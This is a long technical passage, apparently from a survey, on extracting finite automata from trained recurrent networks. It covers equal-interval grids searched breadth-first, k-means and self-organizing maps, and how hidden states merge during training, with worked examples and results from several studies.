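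Clusters rarely matched the states of the minimal automaton one to one. With exactly as many clusters as states, k-means was perfect for only 49 networks, or about 4 per cent. The other networks may have had extra clusters, but k-means can also split a single elongated group in two.

A second experiment gives better evidence of extra clusters. Muškardin and colleagues wrote automata directly into tanh networks, using a construction that creates one cluster for each combination of a state and an incoming symbol. They then added random noise to the weights and retrained the networks, 95 of which reached 100 per cent accuracy. The automata had 7 states on average, while mean shift with bandwidth α/4 found about 25 clusters per network and was perfect in 93 of the 95 cases. These networks had compact clusters, with several for each state, but their starting weights favoured this arrangement,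 so they are not typical of networks trained from scratch.

A clustering can have more clusters than there are Nerode classes and still yield the correct automaton, as long as no cluster mixes two classes. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from some of their perfect clusterings, and minimizing those automata produced the correct ones.

Ambiguity also varied with the type of network. GRUs had the lowest, and both classifiers were perfect for 88 per cent of them. Simple networks with ReLU had the highest, possibly because ReLU values have no upper limit, whereas tanh neurons can settle near −1 and 1.

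The labels come from the language, not the network, so if a network has learned a slightly different language, the measure can penalize clusters that describe the network correctly. The results are also mostly for strings about as short as those used in training, where Zeng and colleagues found good clusters too. On sequences of 100 to 200 symbols, the study found that ambiguity stayed constant when the network stayed accurate.

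### How hidden states merge during training

Muškardin and colleagues also found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose during training. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, examined this process more closely on streaming parity, a task in which the network must report after every symbol whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. They trained a simple recurrent network with 100 ReLU neurons on all strings of length 10 or less, starting from small random weights. At each epoch they extracted an automaton by running the network on all the training strings and treating two hidden states as the same if the distance between them was less than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of the hidden states.

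At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, in which every string led to its own state. The tree could store the right answer for every training string, but it had no transitions for longer ones. Around the time the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Transitions from the ends of the tree led back to existing states, until the automaton was finite and could read strings of any length. The error on long strings dropped suddenly, for all lengths at once, and the network remained accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

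Van Rossem and Saxe propose an explanation based on continuity, meaning that nearby hidden states give similar outputs. Suppose two strings require the same outputs after every continuation, and the network already gives the right outputs for one of them. Moving the other string's hidden state closer to the first's then tends to correct its outputs too, so gradient descent can reduce the error by bringing the two states together.

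In their simplified model, two hidden states merge if the strings agree on all later outputs and

C < N · G^(n − m)

N is the number of continuations in the training data, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation, which is 0 here. G is the average factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and is below 1. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. For a given N, the right-hand side grows as the strings get longer or the initial weights get smaller, so merging requires long enough strings, enough data and small enough initial weights. The model considers only pairs of nearby hidden states and leaves out noise and the effects of shared weights. Its main prediction still held in the experiment, where all 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on every future output.

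The experiments also showed the sharp boundary that the condition implies. Accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 100 per cent when there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Networks on both sides of the boundary fitted their training data, but those with too little data or initial weights that were too large kept the tree. A linear output layer could still separate their hidden states into even and odd on the training strings, but the states had not merged into a finite set. A perfect training score is therefore not enough to show that a network has the clusters that extraction needs, and accuracy on much longer strings is better evidence.

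van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh neurons and on tasks from random automata with up to seven states. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed no clear merging in its hidden states, although its attention patterns did merge.

Even in the recurrent networks that generalized perfectly, many hidden states that could have merged stayed apart. Those for short strings tended not to, and some pairs may never have come close enough to merge. The final automaton for parity had far more than the two states it needed, and minimization had to remove the rest. These surplus states could be one reason k-means did much better with eight clusters per state than with one.

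## Equal-interval grids explored by breadth-first search

The oldest extraction method divides the hidden-state space into equal cells in advance, rather than clustering the hidden states, and then runs the network to find which cells its hidden states fall in. Giles and colleagues described it in 1991 under the name dynamic state partitioning and again in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), and Omlin and Giles used it in 1996.

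### The algorithm

Suppose a network has N hidden neurons, each with values between 0 and 1. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a whole number q, the quantization level, and cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals. A cell is one combination of intervals, so there are qᴺ cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial hidden state the start state of the automaton, with the initial hidden state as its representative. Put this state in a queue.
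3. Take the first state out of the queue. It is accepting if the network accepts at its representative.
4. For each symbol, run the network for one step from the representative and find the cell that contains the result. If this cell is new, open an automaton state for it, make the result its representative, and put the state at the end of the queue. Whether the cell is new or not, draw a transition to its state.
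5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.

With q = 2, finding the cell means rounding each value to 0 or 1. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a hidden state with values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 becomes 1, 0, 0. Rounding puts 0.51 and 0.99 in the same interval but separates 0.51 from 0.49.

The queue makes the search breadth-first, so it covers all the states one symbol away from the start before those two symbols away. The first hidden state to reach a cell represents it. When another hidden state later reaches the same cell, the search records the transition and discards that hidden state.

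This rule makes the automaton deterministic because each state has one representative, the network maps that representative to one point for each symbol, and that point lies in one cell. The automaton is also complete, meaning that no transition is missing, because the search queues every state and tries every symbol from it. The search must end because there are finitely many cells. If it opens S states and the alphabet has m symbols, it takes S × m network steps.

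Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, point out that the search is guaranteed to produce a DFA from any network and any finite partition. It will produce one even from a network that has learned a non-regular language, so obtaining a DFA is no evidence that the network behaves like one.

The search guarantees only that an automaton with S states agrees with the network on at least S strings, one per state. Each state's representative is the hidden state the network reaches after reading some string, and the automaton makes the same decision as the network on that string. Whether they agree on other strings depends on the partition.

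Giles and colleagues note that the branching order of the search can also change the extracted automaton, since it can change which hidden state reaches a cell first. The order doesn't matter when the partition is exact.

### An example with two neurons

Omlin and Giles illustrate the search with two hidden neurons and q = 3, where it enters six of the nine cells. The following network gives the same counts and is simple enough to work through by hand. Its neurons have the values a and b, and x is again 1 for the symbol 1 and 0 for the symbol 0:

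a′ = 0.5a + 0.5x

b′ = a

Both neurons start at 0, and the network accepts if a is above 2/3 at the end of the string. The second neuron stores the previous value of the first. Since q = 3, each range has a low, a middle and a high third.

The search starts at (0, 0), in the cell where both values are low. This cell becomes state A. Symbol 0 leaves the network at (0, 0), which gives a loop from A to itself. Symbol 1 takes it to (0.5, 0), where a is in the middle third, so the search adds state B. From (0.5, 0), symbol 0 leads to (0.25, 0.5) and symbol 1 leads to (0.75, 0.5). Both are in new cells, which become states C and D.

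State C is the first state from which the network reaches already visited cells by a new route. From (0.25, 0.5), symbol 0 leads to (0.125, 0.25), where both values are low. That cell already belongs to A, so the search adds a transition to A and discards the new hidden state. Symbol 1 leads to (0.625, 0.25), which is in B's cell. Exploring state D then adds two more states, E and F. Their transitions all lead to existing states, and the queue is empty after 12 network steps.

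| State | String that first reaches it | Representative (a, b) | Thirds | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | empty | (0, 0) | low, low | A | B | no |
| B | 1 | (0.5, 0) | middle, low | C | D | no |
| C | 10 | (0.25, 0.5) | low, middle | A | B | no |
| D | 11 | (0.75, 0.5) | high, middle | E | F | yes |
| E | 110 | (0.375, 0.75) | middle, high | C | D | no |
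| F | 111 | (0.875, 0.75) | high, high | E | F | yes |

No string leads to the other three cells. The first neuron cannot jump between the low and high thirds in one step, and it never stays in the middle third two steps in a row.

This partition happens to be exact, because each symbol sends each third of a's range into a single third. For example, if a is between 1/3 and 2/3, symbol 0 puts it between 1/6 and 1/3, and symbol 1 puts it between 2/3 and 5/6. The automaton therefore agrees with the network on every string.

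The automaton isn't minimal, though. A and C have the same transitions and the same decision, as do B and E, and D and F. Minimization merges each pair, leaving three states that act as a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2. A 1 raises the count unless it is already 2, and a 0 lowers it unless it is already 0. The automaton accepts when the count is 2. The second neuron doubled the number of states without affecting the decision.

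### Conflicts that the search misses

The same search runs on any partition, including the bad cut at 0.9 on the one-neuron network h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x. The search starts at h = 0, in the lower region. Symbol 0 leads to h = 0 and symbol 1 leads to h = 0.8, which is in the same region. The search therefore ends after two steps with a one-state automaton that rejects every string.

The region has both an output conflict and a transition conflict, but this result doesn't show either one. The search computes transitions and decisions only from the representative, 0. It discards 0.8 as soon as it has found the region that contains it, so it never compares the two hidden states.

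Comparing the network's decisions at 0 and 0.8 when the search reached 0.8 would have caught this error, because the outputs conflict. Detecting the transition conflict requires running the network one more step from 0.8.

Checking arrivals doesn't always help. With q = 2 instead of 3, the search opens four states on the two-neuron network, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the strings that end in 11. But the network also accepts 1101, which brings a to 0.6875. That hidden state is in the cell represented by (0.5, 0), where the network rejects. The search misses this conflict because 110 leads to (0.375, 0.75), in a cell that 10 has already reached. It discards that hidden state and so never computes the one for 1101. The eight hidden states it does compute show no conflict.

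Raising q to 4 doesn't correct the error. The search then finds eight states, but the automaton still accepts the same wrong language, because one of the cells includes values of a on both sides of 2/3. Increasing q moves the cuts as well as adding more, so a finer grid can lose a correctly placed cut that a coarser grid had.

This doesn't contradict Casey's theorem, which applies only to networks that work reliably under noise. The two-neuron network isn't reliable in this sense. Some strings bring *a* arbitrarily close to 2/3 from either side, so there is no gap between accepted and rejected hidden states, and a little noise can change the decision.

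### An unknown grammar with ten states

In their experiment with the hidden ten-state automaton, Giles and colleagues trained two networks with six hidden neurons and two with ten, starting from random weights between −1 and 1. An extra symbol marked the end of each training string. The researchers first trained each network on a small subset of the strings. Whenever the network had learned the subset or reached the limit of 1,000 epochs, they added ten strings that it still misclassified. Both ten-neuron networks and one of the six-neuron networks learned all the training strings.

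Since the researchers did not know the right automaton, they needed a rule for choosing among the ones they extracted. They varied q and suggested varying the branching order, the number of neurons and the initial weights too. They then looked for minimal automata that appeared repeatedly and preferred the smallest and most frequent one.

The six-neuron network produced the same ten-state automaton at q = 2, 3 and 4, even though these settings give 64, 729 and 4,096 cells. One of the ten-neuron networks also produced it at q = 2, which gives 1,024 cells. The minimal automata at other settings all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers chose the ten-state automaton, and it was correct.

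When one small automaton appears repeatedly among many large, unrelated ones, that is good evidence for it, especially here, where it came from two networks of different sizes. The transitions produced by a bad partition tend to depend on where its cuts happen to fall, so two bad partitions are unlikely to agree on 100 states. Small wrong automata can recur more easily. On the two-neuron network above, q = 2 and q = 4 both give the language of strings ending in 11, whose minimal automaton has three states, as many as the correct one. Someone who tried only q = 2, 3 and 4 would find the wrong automaton twice and the right one once. Testing the automata on the training strings would expose the mistake if those strings included 1101.

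Giles and colleagues suggest that the chosen automaton was more accurate than the networks because errors can accumulate while a network reads a long string. The first-visit rule prevents this in the automaton, because every transition comes from a representative that the network reached without drifting far.

The drifting neuron with the update h′ = g(8h − 5.1) for each 0 shows the effect. It should stay high through any run of 0s but eventually falls. With q = 2, the representative of the upper cell is the neuron's starting value, 0.95. A 0 takes it to 0.92, which is in the same cell, so the automaton loops on 0 and stays in the upper state through any run of 0s. But from 0.62, which is also in the upper cell, a 0 leads to 0.47, in the lower cell. By ignoring this transition conflict, the search produces an automaton that handles long runs of 0s correctly even though the network does not,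 so the automaton is a poor tool for finding the network's errors on long strings.

Giles and colleagues also extracted automata from a network with four hidden neurons while it was learning Tomita language 4. The extracted automata began small, grew, and then shrank as the network learned the language, much like the automata that van Rossem and Saxe later followed during training. The raw automata were larger for larger q, but once the network had learned the language, minimization reduced them to four states whatever the value of q. The raw automata all seemed to differ, even when they had the same number of states.

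### The number of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons:

| Hidden neurons | Cells at q = 2 | Cells at q = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | about 7 × 10²³ |
| 500 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | about 4 × 10²³⁸ |

These are upper limits. The search processes only the cells it enters, without listing them all in advance, and Giles and colleagues found that it entered far fewer than the maximum in their small networks. In the experiment on language 4, the four neurons give 256 cells at q = 4, but the raw automata never had more than about 35 states during training.

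Very fine grids are practical in very small networks. Blair and Pollack's lattices for networks with two hidden neurons correspond to q = 200 and q = 500, or 40,000 and 250,000 cells. They represented each cell by its lattice point instead of the first hidden state to fall in it. For a network that had just learned its training strings for language 6, the largest automaton had 7,123 states on the coarser lattice and 39,200 on the finer one. This growth suggested that the network's language was not regular. After further training, the automaton extracted from the same network had three states, the minimum, on both lattices.

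Regular languages sometimes needed high resolution too. The network for language 5, whose hidden states formed no visible clusters, gave 21 states on the coarser lattice and 7 on the finer one. Blair and Pollack did not claim that their method would be efficient in higher dimensions. With six neurons, q = 500 gives more than 10¹⁶ cells.

The number of cells the search enters depends on how the hidden states spread across the cuts. Suppose a neuron's value varies around 0.5 without affecting any later decision. With q = 2, this neuron can split every state of the automaton in two, as the second neuron did in the example above. If k such neurons vary independently, they can split each state into 2ᵏ cells. The grid cuts the range of every neuron in the same way, so it cannot leave these neurons uncut.

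### Grids on LSTMs and GRUs

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on much larger networks than those of the 1990s. They generated 30 random minimal automata: ten with five states and three symbols, ten with five states and five symbols, and ten with ten states and three symbols. For each automaton they trained a two-layer LSTM and a two-layer GRU at each of the hidden sizes 50, 100 and 500. Most of the 180 networks learned their languages perfectly or almost perfectly.

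The researchers set q to 2, the smallest value that divides the space, and stopped each search after 500 seconds. Because the hidden states of an LSTM have no fixed bounds, there is no range to cut into equal intervals, so they cut each dimension at 0.

Many of the searches reached the time limit before finishing, which left automata with missing transitions. Weiss and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of test strings for which the automaton has a complete path. The table gives averages over ten networks, with coverage measured on strings of length 100.

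| States and symbols of the true automaton | Hidden size | States extracted from LSTMs | Coverage, LSTMs | States extracted from GRUs | Coverage, GRUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 50 | 16,868 | 100% | 21,359 | 100% |
| 5 and 3 | 100 | 40,088 | 100% | 49,203 | 100% |
| 5 and 3 | 500 | 60,295 | 42% | 82,933 | 13% |
| 5 and 5 | 50 | 29,472 | 100% | 42,008 | 100% |
| 5 and 5 | 100 | 47,873 | 91% | 60,089 | 67% |
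| 5 and 5 | 500 | 39,508 | 0% | 49,206 | 0% |
| 10 and 3 | 50 | 77,538 | 44% | 100,417 | 27% |
| 10 and 3 | 100 | 83,402 | 32% | 103,488 | 34% |
| 10 and 3 | 500 | 64,720 | 0% | 82,378 | 0% |

Even in the easiest case, the search opened almost 17,000 states for a language that needs five, or about 3,400 for each state needed. Twelve neurons that vary independently around their cuts would be enough to split one state into this many, since they can produce 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Minimization can merge equivalent states only after the search has finished, so it doesn't shorten the search.

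The largest networks sometimes have fewer extracted states than medium-sized ones, but this doesn't mean they were easier. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, the first version of this work, explain that each step of a larger network takes longer to compute, so the search visits fewer states in the available time. In their 50-second runs with three-symbol alphabets, the automata from GRUs with hidden size 50 had about 4,500 states, while those from GRUs with hidden size 500 had about 1,200.

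On the strings that the automata covered, their agreement with the networks was at least 94 per cent and usually 100 per cent. Weiss and colleagues offer two explanations. Cutting each dimension once may be enough to capture the differences between the network's states, or there may have been so many cells that almost every hidden state had one to itself. In the second case, the automaton would merely repeat what the network did on the strings the search had tried, and its accuracy would be little evidence of how well it matched the network on other strings.

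The second explanation cannot account for every case. On the five-state languages with three symbols, the automata from networks with hidden sizes 50 and 100 also covered all the test strings of length 1,000 and agreed with the networks on them. The search cannot have visited a separate cell for every hidden state along such strings, so the transitions must have led back to existing states and still preserved the right decisions. The grid worked for these networks, but the automata were enormous. The results for the networks with low coverage are consistent with either explanation.

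*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* calls this explosion in the number of states unavoidable when the method is applied to LSTMs and GRUs. The results from 2022 support this with regard to the automaton's size, but also show that a search can still finish. In the first version of the study, no search finished, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds. This may be because Weiss and colleagues trained the later networks to give the right answer after every prefix of a training string, which may have made their hidden states more orderly.

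Small automata existed for these networks. Weiss and colleagues' own method, which starts with a coarse partition and splits regions only when there is evidence against them, took about 16 seconds on average for the LSTMs with hidden size 500 that had learned ten-state languages. It returned ten-state automata that agreed with the networks on all the test strings. K-means took about 251 seconds on the same networks, including the time to try seven numbers of clusters, and gave automata with about 12 states and 89 to 93 per cent agreement. After 503 seconds, the grid search had opened nearly 65,000 states but covered none of the test strings of length 50.

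## k-means and other methods based on cluster centres

One can run the network, collect a sample of its hidden states, and use a clustering algorithm to define the regions, instead of fixing a grid in advance. The most common algorithm is k-means, which represents each region by its centre and assigns every hidden state to the region with the nearest centre.

### How k-means works

Given a sample of hidden states and a whole number k, k-means looks for the k centres that minimize

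J = Σ ‖h − c(h)‖²

The sum runs over all the hidden states h in the sample, and c(h) is the centre nearest to h. The distance is Euclidean, so ‖h − c(h)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between h and c(h) over all neurons.

Finding the best possible centres takes too long for large samples. K-means instead begins with k provisional centres, often hidden states picked at random from the sample, and alternates two steps:

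1. Assign each hidden state to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the hidden states assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J, because the mean of a group is the point with the smallest total squared distance to its members. There are only finitely many ways to divide a sample into k groups, so eventually no hidden state changes its centre and the algorithm stops.

For example, the one-neuron network h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x accepts the strings that end in 1. Strings of up to two symbols lead it to the hidden states 0, 0.16, 0.8 and 0.96. If k-means starts with k = 2 and centres at 0 and 0.16, three of the four hidden states are nearest to 0.16, so that centre moves to their mean, 0.64. The hidden state 0.16 is now closer to the centre at 0, so it joins that cluster. The centres move to 0.08 and 0.88 and stay there. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.48, which gives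 an exact partition.

The result can depend on the starting centres. Suppose the sample of hidden states is 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, and k = 3. The best clusters are {0, 0.1}, {0.5, 0.6} and {0.9, 1}, with J = 0.015. But if the starting centres are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, k-means puts 0 and 0.1 in separate clusters and the other four hidden states in a third, with its centre at 0.75. Each hidden state is then nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops with J = 0.17. The usual remedy is to run k-means several times from different starting centres and keep the result with the lowest J. Using more centres than there are groups also helps, since every group is then more likely to get at least one.

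### How the regions differ from grid cells

The number of regions is k, regardless of how many neurons the network has. With 500 neurons and k = 20, finding the region of a hidden state takes 20 distance calculations, each with 500 squared differences, or 10,000 squared differences in all.

The regions also lie where the sampled hidden states are. The boundary between two neighbouring regions is the plane halfway between their centres, and it can run at any angle, whereas a grid's cuts are always perpendicular to one neuron's axis. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) preferred k-means to equal intervals for LSTMs and GRUs partly because k directly controls how coarse the partition is.

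A boundary halfway between two centres doesn't necessarily fall in the gap between two clusters. Suppose the hidden states of one automaton state are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, those of another lie between 0.7 and 0.72, and the centres are at 0.3 and 0.71. The boundary is at 0.505, so the hidden states between 0.505 and 0.6 are assigned to the wrong centre. In the next round they pull that centre down, which makes the error worse. More centres would help here too, since several small regions can cover a wide cluster.

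The clustering also depends on the sample, because J counts every sampled hidden state and so gives common automaton states more weight than rare ones. Tomita language 1 contains only strings of 1s, so half of random strings are in the dead state after one symbol and three quarters after two. K-means may then use most of its centres to divide up the dead state.

### The procedure of Zeng and colleagues

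Zeng and colleagues introduced k-means to automaton extraction in 1993 as an alternative to dividing the space evenly. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on the training strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Apply k-means to these hidden states, with random starting centres and a deliberately large k, such as 20.
3. Make each cluster a state of the automaton, with the cluster's centre as its representative.
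4. For each centre and each symbol, set the hidden neurons to the centre's values, run the network for one step, and find the centre nearest to the result. Draw a transition to that centre's state.
5. Minimize the automaton with Moore's algorithm.

A state is accepting if the network accepts at its centre. With k = 20 and two symbols, the fourth step takes only 40 network steps.

Zeng and colleagues reported that large values of k gave more reliable results, but they gave no figures. Their languages needed between two and seven states, so k = 20 allowed several clusters per state. Minimization removes the surplus states but cannot separate two automaton states that share a cluster, so it is safer to set k too high than too low.

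In the one-neuron example with centres at 0.08 and 0.88, symbol 0 takes the centres to 0.016 and 0.176, which are both closer to 0.08. Symbol 1 takes them to 0.816 and 0.976, which are both closer to 0.88. This gives the correct two-state automaton.

However, no string leads this network to 0.08. Reading a 0 reduces the hidden state to a fifth of its previous value, so the network could only reach 0.08 from 0.4, which it never visits. This is the main difference from the grid search, where each representative is a hidden state that some string produces. A centre is an average, and the network may never have been anywhere near it during training. This is harmless in the example because the network treats all values around 0.08 alike. But if a cluster mixes accepted and rejected hidden states, we may learn little about either group from the network's decision at their average. Using the sampled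 hidden state closest to the centre would avoid unvisited representatives, but the cluster would still mix accepted and rejected states.

One way to test a cluster centre is to replace a network's internal state with it and check the resulting predictions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) applied this test to small transformers, which look back at all the earlier symbols instead of carrying a hidden state forward. The transformers learned to predict sequences from a random process with four states, and k-means with k = 4 grouped their internal activations. Replacing an activation with the centre for a given state should make the transformer predict the symbols typical of that state. This worked in part when the symbols revealed the states fairly clearly. The divergence from the correct prediction, which is 0 for a perfect match, fell from 0.785 to 0.323 with the right centre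 and rose to 0.938 with a wrong one.

The same experiments included an untrained transformer as a control, which studies of extraction often lack. In the easiest setting, its clusters reproduced the transitions of the random process almost as well as a trained transformer's, with an error of 0.120 compared with 0.114. Shuffling the cluster labels gave an error of 0.379. Plausible clusters and transitions are therefore not enough to show that training created them. Something similar can happen in a recurrent network, because an update that contracts strongly can group hidden states by the most recent symbols even without training.

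Zeng and colleagues also found a way to avoid choosing k. In their modified network, each hidden value becomes either 0.2 or 0.8 before it feeds into the next step, during training as well as testing. The hidden states are then isolated points that need no clustering. For language 4 (strings without 000), the network had six such points, and minimizing the six-state automaton gave the correct four states. Training took about 30 per cent more epochs. The method needs a specially trained network, so it cannot be used to extract an automaton from an existing one.

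### Results on the Tomita languages

Wang and colleagues tested k-means extraction more systematically. For each Tomita language, they trained ten second-order networks, each with a different random initial hidden state, on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They extracted an automaton from every network with every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts per language. They chose each transition by majority vote among the recorded hidden states instead of running the network from the cluster centres. An attempt succeeded if the automaton correctly classified every test string, also 3 to 15 symbols long.

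The success rate averaged 75 per cent and ranged from 50 per cent for language 3 to 100 per cent for language 1. These rates depend heavily on the range of k. Because the networks were never given strings shorter than three symbols, the extracted automata needed extra states to handle the beginning of a string. They had six states instead of five for language 3, five instead of four for language 4, and seven instead of five for language 7. k-means cannot produce a six-state automaton when k is 3, 4 or 5. If all 30 attempts on language 3 with these values failed, the success rate for the remaining values was 65 per cent.

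For every language except 1 and 2, accuracy was poor and varied widely between networks when k was below 8. Wang and colleagues explain that when k is too small, the clustering merges groups of hidden states that should be separate, which causes transition conflicts. With larger k, accuracy rose and varied less between networks.

They also measured how well separated the clusters were, using the silhouette coefficient. For each hidden state, this compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

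silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A value near 1 means that the hidden state is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The average was lower and less stable for k below 6, and changed little once k was large. Wang and colleagues infer that the extra centres collect a few outliers and leave the main clusters intact. That is plausible for their networks, but extra centres can also split a large cluster, as they would in the one-neuron network, whose clusters contain smaller clusters.

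Larger networks were less sensitive to the choice of k. On language 3, networks with more than 20 hidden neurons gave the correct automaton for most values of k, while smaller ones did so only for a narrow range.

Some automata were much more accurate than their networks on long strings. The table lists each network's accuracy on test strings of 3 to 15 symbols, and the accuracy of the network and its automaton on 100,000 random strings of length 200.

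| Language | Training epochs | Network, short strings | Network, length 200 | Automaton, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 4 | 70 | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The figures for languages 3 and 4 are less impressive than they look, because a machine that rejected every string would score almost 100 per cent on both. Only about one in 17 million random strings of length 200 avoids 000 and so belongs to language 4, and members of language 3 are rarer still. The network for language 4 scored 1 per cent because it accepted nearly all of the random strings, probably through the kind of drift that merges clusters on long inputs. The automaton avoids this error, but short strings are needed to show whether it has learned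 the language.

Language 5 (even numbers of both symbols) is a harder test because half of all strings of length 200 belong to it. Extraction produced the correct automaton for this language only once the network had stopped making mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found that an incorrect automaton can classify long strings more accurately than the network it was extracted from. They trained networks with only nine hidden neurons on languages 3 and 4 until the networks classified all the short test strings correctly. The extracted automata were incorrect and scored 93 and 98 per cent on these strings. As the strings grew longer, up to length 200, the networks made more errors and the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues again attribute this to the growing share of strings that don't belong to the language, most of which the incorrect automata also reject. Such an automaton might be a useful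 classifier, but it disagrees with the network more as strings get longer, so it describes the network less accurately.

Merrill and Tsilivis repeated the method on simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden neurons, setting k to 20. It found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6, and inspection by hand suggested that the exact value of k mattered little. For language 7 it produced a one-state automaton, which must accept or reject everything, and its accuracy was 57 per cent. Another extraction method reached 99.6 per cent on the same language, so the networks did not cause the failure.

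### Self-organizing maps

Tino and Sajda (1995), in *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural-Network Model*, replaced k-means with a self-organizing map. This method also assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, but the centres are connected in a fixed pattern, and neighbours in the pattern move together. The algorithm goes through the hidden states one at a time and updates each centre c by

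c ← c + η · a · (h − c)

where η is a small step size. The factor a is 1 for the centre nearest to h, smaller for its neighbours in the pattern, and 0 for centres far away in it. Without neighbours, this would be a version of k-means that updates after every hidden state.

The connections between centres make the starting positions less important, because a centre that begins far from all the hidden states is pulled towards them by its neighbours. The connections can also pull a centre into the empty space between two clusters. Tino and Sajda used a star-shaped pattern, in which several chains of centres meet in the middle. They extracted Mealy machines, which are transducers that output one symbol on each transition, instead of DFAs.

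By 2006, researchers had tried about eight ways of partitioning hidden states, including k-means, self-organizing maps and fuzzy clustering. Jacobsson found no study that compared them with each other for extraction.

### Why Euclidean distance can mislead

All these methods assume that hidden states close together behave alike. Adding one neuron to the example network is enough to break this assumption. Let the new neuron v store ten times the previous value of h:

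h′ = 0.2h + 0.8x

v′ = 10h

Both start at 0. The network still accepts if h is above 0.5, and v has no effect on any decision. The four strings of length 2 lead to these hidden states:

| String | h | v | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 01 | 0.8 | 0 | accept |
| 10 | 0.16 | 8 | reject |
| 11 | 0.96 | 8 | accept |

The network accepts one of the strings 00 and 01 and rejects the other, although their hidden states are only 0.8 apart. The hidden states for 00 and 10 are about 8 apart, but the network responds the same way to any later input after either string.

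A lower J does not guarantee a better automaton. With k = 2, grouping these hidden states by the decision gives J = 64.03, while grouping them by v gives J = 0.64. Minimising J therefore favours the grouping by v, which puts one accepted and one rejected hidden state in each cluster. The centres are (0.4, 0), where the network rejects, and (0.56, 8), where it accepts. From these centres, the procedure of Zeng and colleagues produces an automaton that accepts every string containing a 1, so it wrongly accepts 10.

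This happens because squared distances give the most weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most, and these may be irrelevant to the network's decisions. A common precaution is to standardize the hidden states first, by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, this reduces J to about 4.2 for the grouping by decision and 3.8 for the grouping by v. The two neurons now count equally, but the wrong grouping still has a slightly lower J, because standardizing doesn't take into account which neuron matters to the decisions.

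Raising k to 4 solves the problem here. Each of the four hidden states becomes a centre, the transitions are correct, and minimization merges the four states into the correct two. A large k thus protects against irrelevant directions as well as bad starting centres, but it makes the automaton larger before minimization.

Ginn and colleagues take both precautions in their work on transducers for real languages, standardizing the hidden states and then running k-means with at least 50 clusters. OPTICS and DBSCAN gave no clear improvement. They then split clusters that had conflicting transitions. The resulting transducer for Cebuano word forms was as accurate as one written by an expert, at 86.5 per cent, but it had 280 states compared with the expert's 30.

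Even without irrelevant neurons, a small distance between two hidden states can grow. For example, a neuron with the update h′ = g(8h − 5) for each 0 has a stable fixed point at about 0.90. Over a run of 0s, it rises to about 0.90 if it starts at 0.81, but falls almost to 0 if it starts at 0.78. These two starting states are 0.03 apart and would almost certainly share a cluster, but after enough 0s they have opposite meanings.

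Kolen raised a general form of this objection in 1994. He argued that hidden states that start close together can diverge exponentially, so a region of any size may contain states that end up in different places. Wang and colleagues gave their networks random initial hidden states, partly to answer him, and concluded that extraction is insensitive to the initial state. Their result suggests that training works from different initial states, since each network learned its language from its own. But it doesn't test Kolen's concern, which was whether two nearby hidden states in the same trained network stay close together.

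Jacobsson concluded that clusters should group hidden states that lead to the same behaviour, rather than states that are close together in space. Dong and colleagues go some way towards this by using the clusters as the automaton's letters instead of its states. They record which cluster the network is in after each word and learn a probabilistic automaton from these sequences. In one film review, with k = 2, the network was in cluster 1 for the words "film", "rival" and "live" and switched to cluster 0 at "fine", where it stayed until it classified the review as positive. Two visits to the same cluster can lead to different automaton states if different continuations tend to follow, so the automaton can use the history to separate hidden states that k-means has put together.

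On real texts, their automata agreed with the networks more than 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 60 per cent for an earlier clustering method that extracted deterministic automata. But these automata read cluster labels instead of words, and only the network can supply those labels, so they describe how the network moves between clusters but cannot replace it.

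## Hierarchical clustering and state merging

Hierarchical clustering produces clusterings of every size in one run, whereas k-means needs a new run for each value of k. Researchers used hierarchical clustering to study recurrent networks before anyone extracted automata from them. Later methods combined it with the accept and reject labels of strings, so that the grouping of hidden states depends on these labels as well as on distance.

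### Building and cutting the tree

Agglomerative clustering, the usual form, starts with each hidden state in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters until only one is left. The joins form a tree, and the height of each join is the distance between the two clusters it combines. Cutting the tree at some height keeps the joins below the cut and undoes those above it.

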